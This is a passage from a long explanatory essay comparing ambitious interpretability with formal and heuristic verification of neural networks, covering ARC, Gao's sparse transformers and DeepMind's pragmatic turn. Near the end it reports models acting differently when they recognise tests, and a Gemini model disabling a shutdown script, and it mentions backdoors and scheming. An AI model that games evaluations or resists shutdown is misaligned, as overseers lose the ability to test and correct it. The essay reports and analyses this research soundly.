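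Training only approximates these weights. ARC divided the possible pairs into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two scores has the form a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, with both coefficients positive. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. This discrepancy tilts the boundary between the two answers, so about one pair in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000, falls on the wrong side. The estimate takes a few operations and is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

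The explanation has a surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them have magnitude greater than 1, 4 from comparing the coefficients in the first four regions, and 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about as many bits, and is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

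The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and its method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

It has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. There are too many regions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for features. They found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number has raised the maximum. They could describe five of the 16 neurons in this way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. Using the same idea, they built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their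 design, and they had no way to account for the errors in their approximations.

Many interpretability researchers would count this as real progress. ARC calls the explanation incomplete because nobody can use it to calculate the 95.3%, and would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers of the post have since found more structure. One reported that the network's accuracy rises to 100% when every number except the two largest is set to zero. In reply, he was asked whether he could use his account to estimate the accuracy by deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

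ARC is stuck at 432 weights, but Gross and colleagues proved a useful bound for a transformer with about 8,300. They could do this because their transformer had a simpler mechanism and they were working to a different standard. Their proofs would not pass ARC's test either, because sampling gives a closer estimate for less work.

Language models can easily perform the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that understanding language models completely practically requires understanding the AlgZoo networks first. ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

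### Whether a good estimate is a form of verification

ARC has written of using explanations to "heuristically verify" properties of networks. Like formal verification, this begins with a precise statement of the inputs and the property. Both can also concern an average instead of every input, as in the theorem that Gross and colleagues proved. But heuristic verification produces an estimate, and the method does not limit how far the true value can lie above or below that estimate.

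In the example with three conditions, if one hidden cause makes all three hold together, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. ARC gives a milder example. The circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true for an eighth of its inputs, but ignoring the repeated x₂ gives an estimate of a sixteenth. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model would be adding the kind of connection that an assumption of independence leaves out.

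ARC replies that if a network behaves very differently from a careful estimate, some structure must explain why, and pointing out that structure will correct the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. It may well be true, but someone still has to notice the discrepancy. A few hundred test runs will reveal it if the behaviour is common, but no practical number of runs will if the behaviour occurs once in a trillion inputs. ARC most wants to replace sampling for such rare behaviours.

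Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a weak requirement for rare events. Suppose one input in a million leads to a catastrophe. An estimator that always gives a probability of zero is off by only one in a million, and the inequality above allows an error of that size until the budget reaches about a million runs. The safety case therefore depends on ARC's estimators doing far better than sampling on trained networks, which ARC expects but has not yet demonstrated on a network of any complexity.

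For these reasons, the estimates shouldn't be called verification, but they could still be valuable. A proved bound can be too loose to use, and people who verify a system against a world model also have to estimate how likely the world model is to be wrong. If a mechanistic estimate agrees with good tests, the two together would be better evidence than the tests alone, because they can fail for different reasons. A developer who reports such an estimate to a regulator should say how thoroughly people have searched for structure that would change it.

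Hilton's October 2024 overview of ARC's research placed heuristic explanations at the base of a diagram leading up to aligned AI. One commenter thought independence assumptions were worth studying but saw no results that justified making them the foundation of the agenda, and compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata. The commenter argued that surprise accounting can grade an interpretation people already have but does not show how to find a better one. The commenter also wanted more experiments on real networks, and asked which independence assumption would suit the random texture of a cat's fur in an image classifier. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and said that his reply did not fully rebut it.

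ARC has since made its claims easier to test. The estimator for random networks is a concrete result, and anyone can try the 432-parameter challenge. But neither resolves the objection about real networks, and ARC's leadership considers the project a gamble. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its executive director describes two bets. The first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is "very likely to be true". The second, that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena, gets less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

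## What ambitious interpretability means and how it differs from verification

ARC and Casper both describe some interpretability research as ambitious, but they mean somewhat different things. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use in calculations, whether or not any person can follow them. Casper applied the term to a proposal that would leave most of the mechanism unexplained. Forum writers have used the term in several ways since at least 2023. Whether complete understanding would serve as a proof depends partly on which meaning they intend.

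### "Very ambitious success"

In a forum comment from around 2023, a sceptic described unusually precisely what ambitious success would mean. The sceptic thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. Researchers would have to be able to divide a model into parts, pick any part at random, and almost always come to understand it very well. They would then combine the explanations to answer questions such as whether the model is deceiving the people who trained it. The part is chosen at random because researchers usually present the parts they managed to explain.

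The comment also quantified "very well", saying that the explanation of a part should account for 90% of the optimization that training applied to it. Roughly, engineers who knew only what the explanations contain should be able to build a model as good as the original was after 90% of its training. This is much stricter than accounting for 90% of the performance, because most of the improvement comes early in training, and the rest comes slowly and takes much more compute. The author guessed that the equivalent share of performance would be well above 99%. By the same measure, an explanation of curve detectors that recovered about half of the performance probably captured well under 10% of the optimization.

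Such an explanation would be very long. The author expected it to be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. It would be shorter because human concepts can stand in for many weights at once. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Someone reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than three years to finish it. This estimate allows only about one bit for each parameter. Developers often store parameters with 16 bits each, which would make the explanation 3.2 million pages long.

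### Why some researchers wanted 99%

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed how good an explanation must be with sceptics from Redwood Research, the group behind causal scrubbing. Researchers commonly score an explanation by running the model with the explanation in place of the real component and measuring how much performance remains. A score of 0% means the model does no better than if the component were replaced with its average output, and 100% means no performance is lost.

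The sceptics objected that this scale makes weak explanations look strong. It starts so low that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4, a far more capable model, because much of predicting text consists of grammar and common phrases. They estimated, without checking the figures closely, that an explanation scoring below 98% against a simple word-frequency baseline would lose the whole difference between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation that scored 90% might therefore cover only what the older model could also do, and leave out whatever made the newer one worth worrying about. They put the right threshold for large models at about 99%.

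Nanda found this argument compelling but didn't accept the number. He thought that GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so researchers could study those cases without explaining everything else. Some of the shortfall might also come from the experiments, since ablation pushes a model into states it doesn't normally enter. He expected models to consist largely of dull rules of thumb that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% extremely hard to reach. But he thought researchers would need something like 99.9% if they wanted to list every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one.

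A complete explanation would have to include what a plausible label leaves out. For example, Nanda cited a neuron that researchers had found to be active on French text as a sign that models contain structure people can understand. The sceptics replied that a model may have many such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job. They thought each probably does something more specific, and that the label "French" may miss much of what it contributes to the model. Nanda agreed that there were several, and that some mattered far more than others.

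Both sides seem right about different questions. A researcher can learn a lot about how a model recognizes French from a partial account of the model. But she can't conclude from that account that the model contains nothing dangerous, because something dangerous could be in the unexplained part.

### Gao's definition

By 2025, Nanda had become more pessimistic and considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead, according to the summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin that year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team announced it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it judges by progress on practical problems.

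Leo Gao defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, wrote that the goal is to "fully understand how neural networks work". This definition is simpler than the one in the 2023 comment and includes no percentages.

Gao gave two reasons for wanting such understanding. The first is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can insert commands that print values, but each printout reveals little and the overall picture may be misleading. With a debugger, she can see what the program is doing and may discover at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks understanding a network's mechanism would help in the same way when different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming, or secretly working towards its own goals.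 The second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next system, or at least of getting some warning before it fails.

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of "full understanding" and proposes measuring progress instead. Researchers could replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its explanation and check that the model still performs well. They could also use causal scrubbing or a successor method to test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He concedes that these measures have gaps too, but points out that AI developers have made rapid progress on their benchmarks without agreeing on a definition of artificial general intelligence.

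That is a good answer to the objection that the field can't tell whether it is improving. But someone who wants to claim that a model is not scheming also has to decide when they have looked hard enough, while a developer can sell a more capable model without deciding that it is finished. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* makes the related complaint that the argument between Gao and Nanda persists because the field has never agreed on what would count as success.

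### Three meanings of "full understanding"

A commenter beneath Gao's post asked what he meant by ambitious interpretability and what it would enable, since a vision for debugging would look quite different. The commenter liked most of the projects Gao described, thought many of them more likely than other approaches to carry over to future AI systems, and suspected that they and Gao might not disagree much about what researchers should do. But they objected to arguing for a research programme by describing the benefits of something that is probably impossible. They went through three possible meanings, from the most demanding to the least.

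**One person can answer any question.** Here a particular person understands the system well enough to answer arbitrary questions about it without passing them on to another system. The commenter considers this unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold. The estimate of 200,000 pages supports the objection. The 2023 comment avoided it by allowing the overall understanding to be implicit, so that no single person would have to keep it all in mind. Researchers would instead look up what they needed in a huge collection of explanations.

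Such a collection would be meant to let a person answer any given question with enough time. The commenter thinks this also fails, at least if the answers have to be perfect, because the person would need to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the system makes her answer wrong.

Whether she must search the whole network depends on what she wants to know. If she wants to know whether a chatbot can be made to explain how to prepare a poison, one successful prompt settles it, and she can ignore the rest of the network. If she wants to say that no prompt will do it, any part she has not examined could matter. Most safety questions are of this second kind. In the network y = |x| + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999), a perfect account of the first two neurons would suggest that y never exceeds 1, which is false because of the third. A sound verifier also searches a network for anything that could overturn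 a general claim, so a person who wanted perfect answers to such questions would need a proof, or something just as hard to get.

**A person's answers are much more reliable than those of less demanding methods, but they aren't proofs.** The Alignment Research Center holds roughly this position, except that it is willing to leave the person out. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but became discouraged by what researchers found inside real models. They found self-repair, as when the backup name movers took over in GPT-2 small, and heads that push against the right answer. Both discoveries contradicted the assumption that there was nothing more to find.

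The commenter then asked why anyone who had conceded this much should still call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic, since pragmatic researchers also want reliable answers without proofs.

Another reader of the post gave a partial reply. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then train the model to reduce it, which may teach the model to hide the signal. This reader thought ambitious work could take people further if it succeeded in time, because they would understand what was going wrong and could correct the cause. The reader considered a research direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of work by AI systems. So even if both groups currently offer the same kind of evidence, they may disagree about how much understanding is eventually possible and how long it is worth waiting for.

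I would add a difference in how the two groups treat whatever they can't explain.

Researchers with the ambitious goal treat whatever is still unexplained as unfinished work, however useful the explained part is. For example, when an account of ARC's 432-parameter network described five of its 16 neurons, ARC called the account incomplete. A pragmatic researcher can stop as soon as the account helps with the problem at hand. On this view, "ambitious" describes the standard researchers hold themselves to, not how close they are to meeting it.

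### Proof without understanding

Verification and complete understanding are different goals, because someone can prove how accurate a network is without understanding how it works. For example, a brute-force check of all 64⁴ sequences proves the max-of-four transformer's exact accuracy, and the person running it doesn't need to know what the network's attention head does, or even that it has one.

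A person who has the complete list of answers can look up what the network does with any sequence, which is arguably a kind of understanding. But the list doesn't describe the network's mechanism, so she couldn't use it to predict what would happen if an engineer changed one of the weights, or to explain why the network fails where it does.

Proofs about parts of the input space also add up to a proof about the whole, which isn't true of explanations. A mathematician who read Gao's post asked whether there might be a mechanistic explanation for each small region of the data but none for the whole. ReLU networks already come close to this. Each combination of active and inactive neurons corresponds to a piece of the input space where the network follows a linear formula, and a verifier that proves a property on every piece has proved it everywhere. But a person who had the formula for every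 piece could still not understand how an ACAS Xu network decides when to advise a turn.

### Understanding without proof

For the opposite case, consider a network built by hand to carry out the Collatz process, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. The network handles the odd numbers. It reads a number in binary, one digit at a time from the right, and carries a value c from each digit to the next, as people do in long multiplication. The carry starts at 1, which supplies the "+ 1". For each digit b, the network computes

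t = 3b + c

new carry = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3) − ReLU(t − 4)

output digit = t − 2 × new carry

and it continues past the last digit, reading zeros, until the carry is 0. The number 3 is 11 in binary. The network outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 from right to left, which makes 1010, or 10, as it should.

A short program runs the network in a loop, much as a chatbot's software runs a language model again for each new word. If the binary number ends in 0, the program drops that digit, which halves the number. Otherwise it runs the network. The program stops when the number reaches 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232.

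This network is fully understood. It has four neurons, each with a known purpose, and the carry is always 0, 1 or 2, so checking six combinations of digit and carry proves that every step is right. But nobody has been able to prove that the loop stops for every starting number, because that is the Collatz conjecture. The specification is clear, and more interpretability research would not help anyone prove that the network meets it.

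Understanding the network gives us a reason to expect that the loop stops. An odd step roughly triples the number and always produces an even one. If the digits behave as though they were random, two halvings follow on average, so the number shrinks to about three quarters of its size each time. ARC would accept this kind of argument as a heuristic explanation, but the argument doesn't rule out an exceptional number that never reaches 1.

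When we don't know whether the loop stops, it seems better to say that we understand the mechanism completely but don't know all of its consequences. Full understanding could instead mean being able to answer any question with enough time. But by that standard nobody fully understands four neurons and a few lines of code, and what is missing is a piece of mathematics about whole numbers.

The example relies on a loop and on unlimited inputs. When a ReLU network runs once on inputs within fixed limits, a complete verifier would eventually settle any question of the usual form, but this can take too long. Anyone can read off which condition each neuron checks in the networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, yet no known method can always determine quickly whether some input satisfies all the conditions. Complete understanding can make a proof easy, as it did for the network that computes a distance,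 but it is not guaranteed to.

### Cases in between

The IOI circuit provides neither a proof nor complete understanding, since it has exceptions and leaves the MLPs unexplained, though it is still informative.

The shorter max-of-four proofs provide some of both, because the researchers understood the attention scores but not the copying, and proved a bound below the true accuracy. Trying to write a proof can also show researchers what they don't yet understand. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross reports that a network's nonlinear operations seem to be the hardest parts to compress, and concludes that researchers should look more closely at what those operations do.

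| Case | What someone has proved | What someone understands |
|---|---|---|
| Distance network | The output never exceeds 1 | The whole mechanism |
| Max-of-four, every sequence checked | The exact accuracy | Nothing about the mechanism |
| Max-of-four, cubic proof | Average accuracy of at least 95.31% | Most of the mechanism, but not the copying |
| Collatz network | Each step is right, but not that the loop always stops | The whole mechanism |
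| IOI circuit | Nothing | Some of the attention heads' roles |

### How the two differ in practice

Verification answers a question chosen in advance, while complete understanding should also let researchers answer questions that come up later. Gao's second reason adds the hope that understanding will carry over to later models. A proof about a network's output generally depends on its exact weights, so a developer has to run the verifier again after further training. But a developer who understands why training produced a certain mechanism may be able to predict what training will produce in the next model.

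A single counterexample makes a verifier's claim false, but it doesn't necessarily refute an explanation such as "this head copies names." A researcher who finds a sentence in which the head does something else may keep the explanation, qualify it or drop it, depending on how often this happens and what she wanted the explanation for. Reports about explanations therefore need a measure of how well the explanation fits the network's behavior, and people have to decide what score is good enough.

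A program can check a written-out proof, but researchers may interpret the same experiments differently. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose treating interpretation as a richer way to evaluate models than benchmark scores, for example by finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Interpretation seems to fit evaluation better than verification, because evaluators already expect incomplete evidence. However, the paper's argument is conditional on our trusting interpretability.

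The most practical difference may be the intended audience. A regulator can rely on a checked proof without following its steps if she understands the specification and trusts the checker. To use an explanation, she must either follow it herself or trust the researchers, who can overestimate how well they understand a model. ARC's explanations are an exception because they are meant for an algorithm, but nobody can check them the way they can check a proof.

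### Whether Casper's label fits

The commenter on Casper's post wanted to prove a relation between two features without explaining the mechanism between them. Gao's definition of ambitious interpretability excludes such a proof. Someone who had one might understand two of a model's thousands of directions but nothing about the layers in between.

Casper had a point about the difficulty. For the guarantee to cover every dangerous request, researchers would have to know that the danger feature never misses one. Nanda thought a search for deceptive features would need the same near-perfect interpretation. The proposal is therefore ambitious about interpreting two features, but it doesn't aim to understand the whole network.

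His label fits best if "ambitious" only means getting more reliable answers than less demanding methods give, without proving the final conclusion. A proved relation between two carefully tested features could offer that. But Gao's critic saw no reason to use the word in that sense. "Conditional guarantee" is a more informative name, because readers will want to know what the condition is.

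## Complete or partial explanation: the evidence and the dispute

In late 2025, interpretability researchers at two AI companies disagreed about whether to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks. In November, OpenAI published small language models trained to be easier to reverse-engineer. In early December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. A few days later, Gao, who led the OpenAI work, published his defence of the goal of complete understanding.

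### Training a network with few connections

The layers of a transformer pass information along a shared list of numbers, called channels. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron connects to almost every channel through its own weight. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

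Gao explains why he chose this method in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Dense networks contain interference weights, which link unrelated features without doing anything useful. Someone tracing a circuit can't easily tell them from the weights that matter. Forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure that a network has no interference weights, though he says it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

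The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the two need different code later.

For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It could keep or remove single neurons and channels, which are much smaller units than the whole attention heads in the IOI circuit. It mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over all the training data. This is slightly stricter than the IOI test, which used averages over sentences built from the task's own templates.

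At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network running, the model did much worse at the task.

Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers were slightly larger after researchers pruned 70% of the weights. These models were far less sparse than OpenAI's, but the result suggests that a network has to learn under the sparsity constraint to benefit from it.

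Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so most of their capacity is wasted when the nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match leading models.

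### Three circuits in detail

The researchers analyzed three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (the neurons and channels that the program could keep or remove) and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model uses it.

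The bracket circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it with only one bracket.

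The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete sparse model. They also made the model close a flat list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above it. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analyzed. These results support the explanation better than a score on familiar examples would, because the researchers used the mechanism to find failures on inputs unlike those in the task.

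Even so, they explained only what these parts do in one task. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Only some of the parts have the same meaning throughout the training data. When Gao announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits. He wrote that whatever holds a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels.

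Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and the researchers call both preliminary.

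### What a score of zero means

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with the IOI circuit, whose 26 heads contain 1,664 channels in total. His team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But he says that the strongest metrics anyone can think of give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones.

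One kind of metric he has in mind is the test mentioned in the previous section, which replaces a feature's activations with ones predicted from its explanation and measures how much performance the network loses. Whoever makes the predictions sees the explanation and the text, but not the network's activations. The score can be written as

score = 1 − (loss with predictions − original loss) / (loss with the feature ablated − original loss)

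If the original loss is 3.00 and ablating the feature raises it to 3.10, predictions that raise it to only 3.02 score 80%. Predictions that raise it to 3.10 score zero, because using them increases the loss as much as removing the feature does.

A reasonable-sounding explanation can easily fail this test. Suppose someone describes the channel that stores list depth in the bracket circuit as "active inside a list". They would predict the same activation in flat and nested lists, and if those predictions replaced the real activations, the network could no longer tell the lists apart. In a related test, Gao and colleagues limited each part of a circuit to two values. Some circuits still worked, while others needed the information in the size of the activation.

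Gao gives no figures for his statement and doesn't say which metrics he means. Causal scrubbing gave partial scores to explanations of small models, so he presumably means something stricter, such as replacing all of a model's features at once on ordinary text. He concludes optimistically that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. But he sees a problem with incentives, because a researcher who adopts a stricter metric may do better work yet publish results that look no more impressive than the old ones.

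In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) estimate more concretely how much remains unexplained. They asked how many of a model's nonzero weights have a short description of when they matter. They set each sampled weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of each weight as short programs. For example, one weight in a model trained on children's stories mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

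To test a description, they switched the weight back on only where the description applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and switching the weight on everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. A description also couldn't apply to more than half the text, because one that applied everywhere would otherwise pass. The table gives the share of weights with a description that passed.

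| Model | On the text used to write it | On new text | Reliably, over ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12% to 31%, but by the strictest test about 85% of the surviving weights in OpenAI's model have no adequate description. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Counting the zeros would make the result look much better. About 99% of that model's weights are zero and need no explanation, so more than 99% of all its weights would count as explained. That figure would be true but would explain very little about how the model works.

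Sparse training makes a clear difference, because the descriptions for dense models mostly failed on new text. But the comparison also shows that researchers can find many convincing descriptions by chance if they test each one only on the text it came from.

### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Again, the sparse models tended to have smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether the models really worked the way the circuits suggested.

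One test used a nonsensical task in which the model was supposed to follow a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Nothing in the stories should have taught a model this rule, but the pruning program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, which asks for "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. By choosing what to delete, pruning can apparently build a mechanism that the network never used.

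This also happened on sensible tasks. In one complete model, an attention head attended back to the name, but after pruning it spread its attention evenly over every word. It still worked because the surviving channels were active almost only on names. Some nodes changed their meaning, including one that classified questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

The most worrying test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. In the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the correct pronoun by matching the gender of the first name, which is the right rule, or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender, which is the wrong one. One of the complete models was right on 81% of sentences in which both people had the same gender, so it can't have been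 relying on the wrong rule, which always fails on them. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced a circuit that followed the wrong rule.

If that circuit were the only evidence, a researcher would have a small, readable and accurate explanation of something the model doesn't do.

Drori's experiments don't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching pronouns to names then needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than it helps. That is plausible for a randomly chosen ablation, but a pruning program tries a great many ablations and keeps those that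 help, so it will find the exceptions. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and wants someone to check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better test of faithfulness.

A commenter who had seen similar problems in other work suggested an adversarial test. Researchers choose which nodes to keep, and an opposing program tries to raise the loss as much as possible by choosing which of the other nodes to ablate. This resembles the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues used in their proofs. But the program might miss the worst combination, so passing this hard test would not prove a bound on the loss.

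*CircuitKIT* (2026) also shows how much the verdict on an explanation depends on the test. It describes a circuit for refusing requests that recovered 85% of the effect when researchers patched in activations softly, but pushed the model towards complying under a hard ablation. Among ten methods for ranking a model's components, those that scored better on patching tended to be worse at identifying which components could be removed without harming accuracy.

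A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Arora and colleagues measure completeness by removing the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. If the circuit is complete, none should. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports faithfulness and completeness for 16 prompts in a model designed for such studies. When each circuit had 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less for only 11 of them. In some of the others, the model had another route to the same word, much as GPT-2 small had backup name movers.

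The most complete explanations of language models cover narrow tasks in small models, and researchers still disagree about whether the tests can distinguish a real mechanism from one that pruning has created.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team says it was disappointed by progress towards complete understanding, including its own. It now most wants to understand the behaviour of large models that reason at length and take many actions, but most existing techniques work poorly on it. Experiments are also hard to interpret because when part of a model is ablated, other parts compensate. The team acknowledges some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but sees no sign that these will become cheap enough for the most capable systems, a view that OpenAI's own figures support.

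The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations using a dictionary of features. They kept reducing the error in reproducing the activations, but could not tell how useful a smaller error was. They learned more by trying to use the dictionaries. For example, they had expected a classifier built from dictionary features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The dictionaries were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when the researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

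The team now starts with a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star, and chooses a proxy task that researchers can attempt on current models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task could be to find a current model that does so and suppress the behaviour. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. The team warns that a method can succeed at the proxy task without achieving the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically.

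Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as his main example. In Anthropic's usual pre-release tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

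Nanda stresses that nobody had to understand the model completely to do this, and that dictionary features did no better than the difference between two prompts. Partial understanding was useful here, since without it Anthropic might have believed the 0%. But the 8% is hard to interpret. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. It could also be lower, if the subtracted direction contained something besides awareness whose removal caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it. As with the danger feature in the earlier example, the conclusion depends on what a direction means.

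The team studied a Gemini model's behaviour without using its internals. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group later found that some models from a different company still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

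### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that large models can be explained mechanistically at all in a form people can understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation someone could keep in mind would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, developers could presumably have built a far simpler and more efficient model.

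They compare AI systems to the weather. Meteorologists study patterns such as fronts and storms rather than every molecule. They argue that interpretability researchers should likewise start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect and change traits such as honesty. They also point to a record of disappointing results. In one case, researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the neurons they identified became less effective when the format of the question changed slightly.

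Most researchers in ambitious interpretability would not require an explanation to fit in a paragraph. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte makes it a billion times smaller, whereas the forum sceptic in the previous section thought success might require an explanation only 1,000 times shorter than the model. People could consult such an explanation without memorizing it, as engineers do with the documentation for an aircraft. The argument about efficiency is also doubtful, because OpenAI's sparse models are easier to explain than dense models of the same ability but need far more compute to run.

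Their argument about exceptions is harder to answer. Researchers shorten an explanation by leaving out unusual cases, which may include a model's most dangerous behaviour. Much of a large model's complexity may exist because no simple rule covers those cases. Gao and colleagues similarly acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole ambitious programme.

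Partial explanations also leave out exceptions, as do the broader patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study. If the risk lies in the exceptions, their argument is a reason not to rely on any of these methods alone.

### What complete understanding might add

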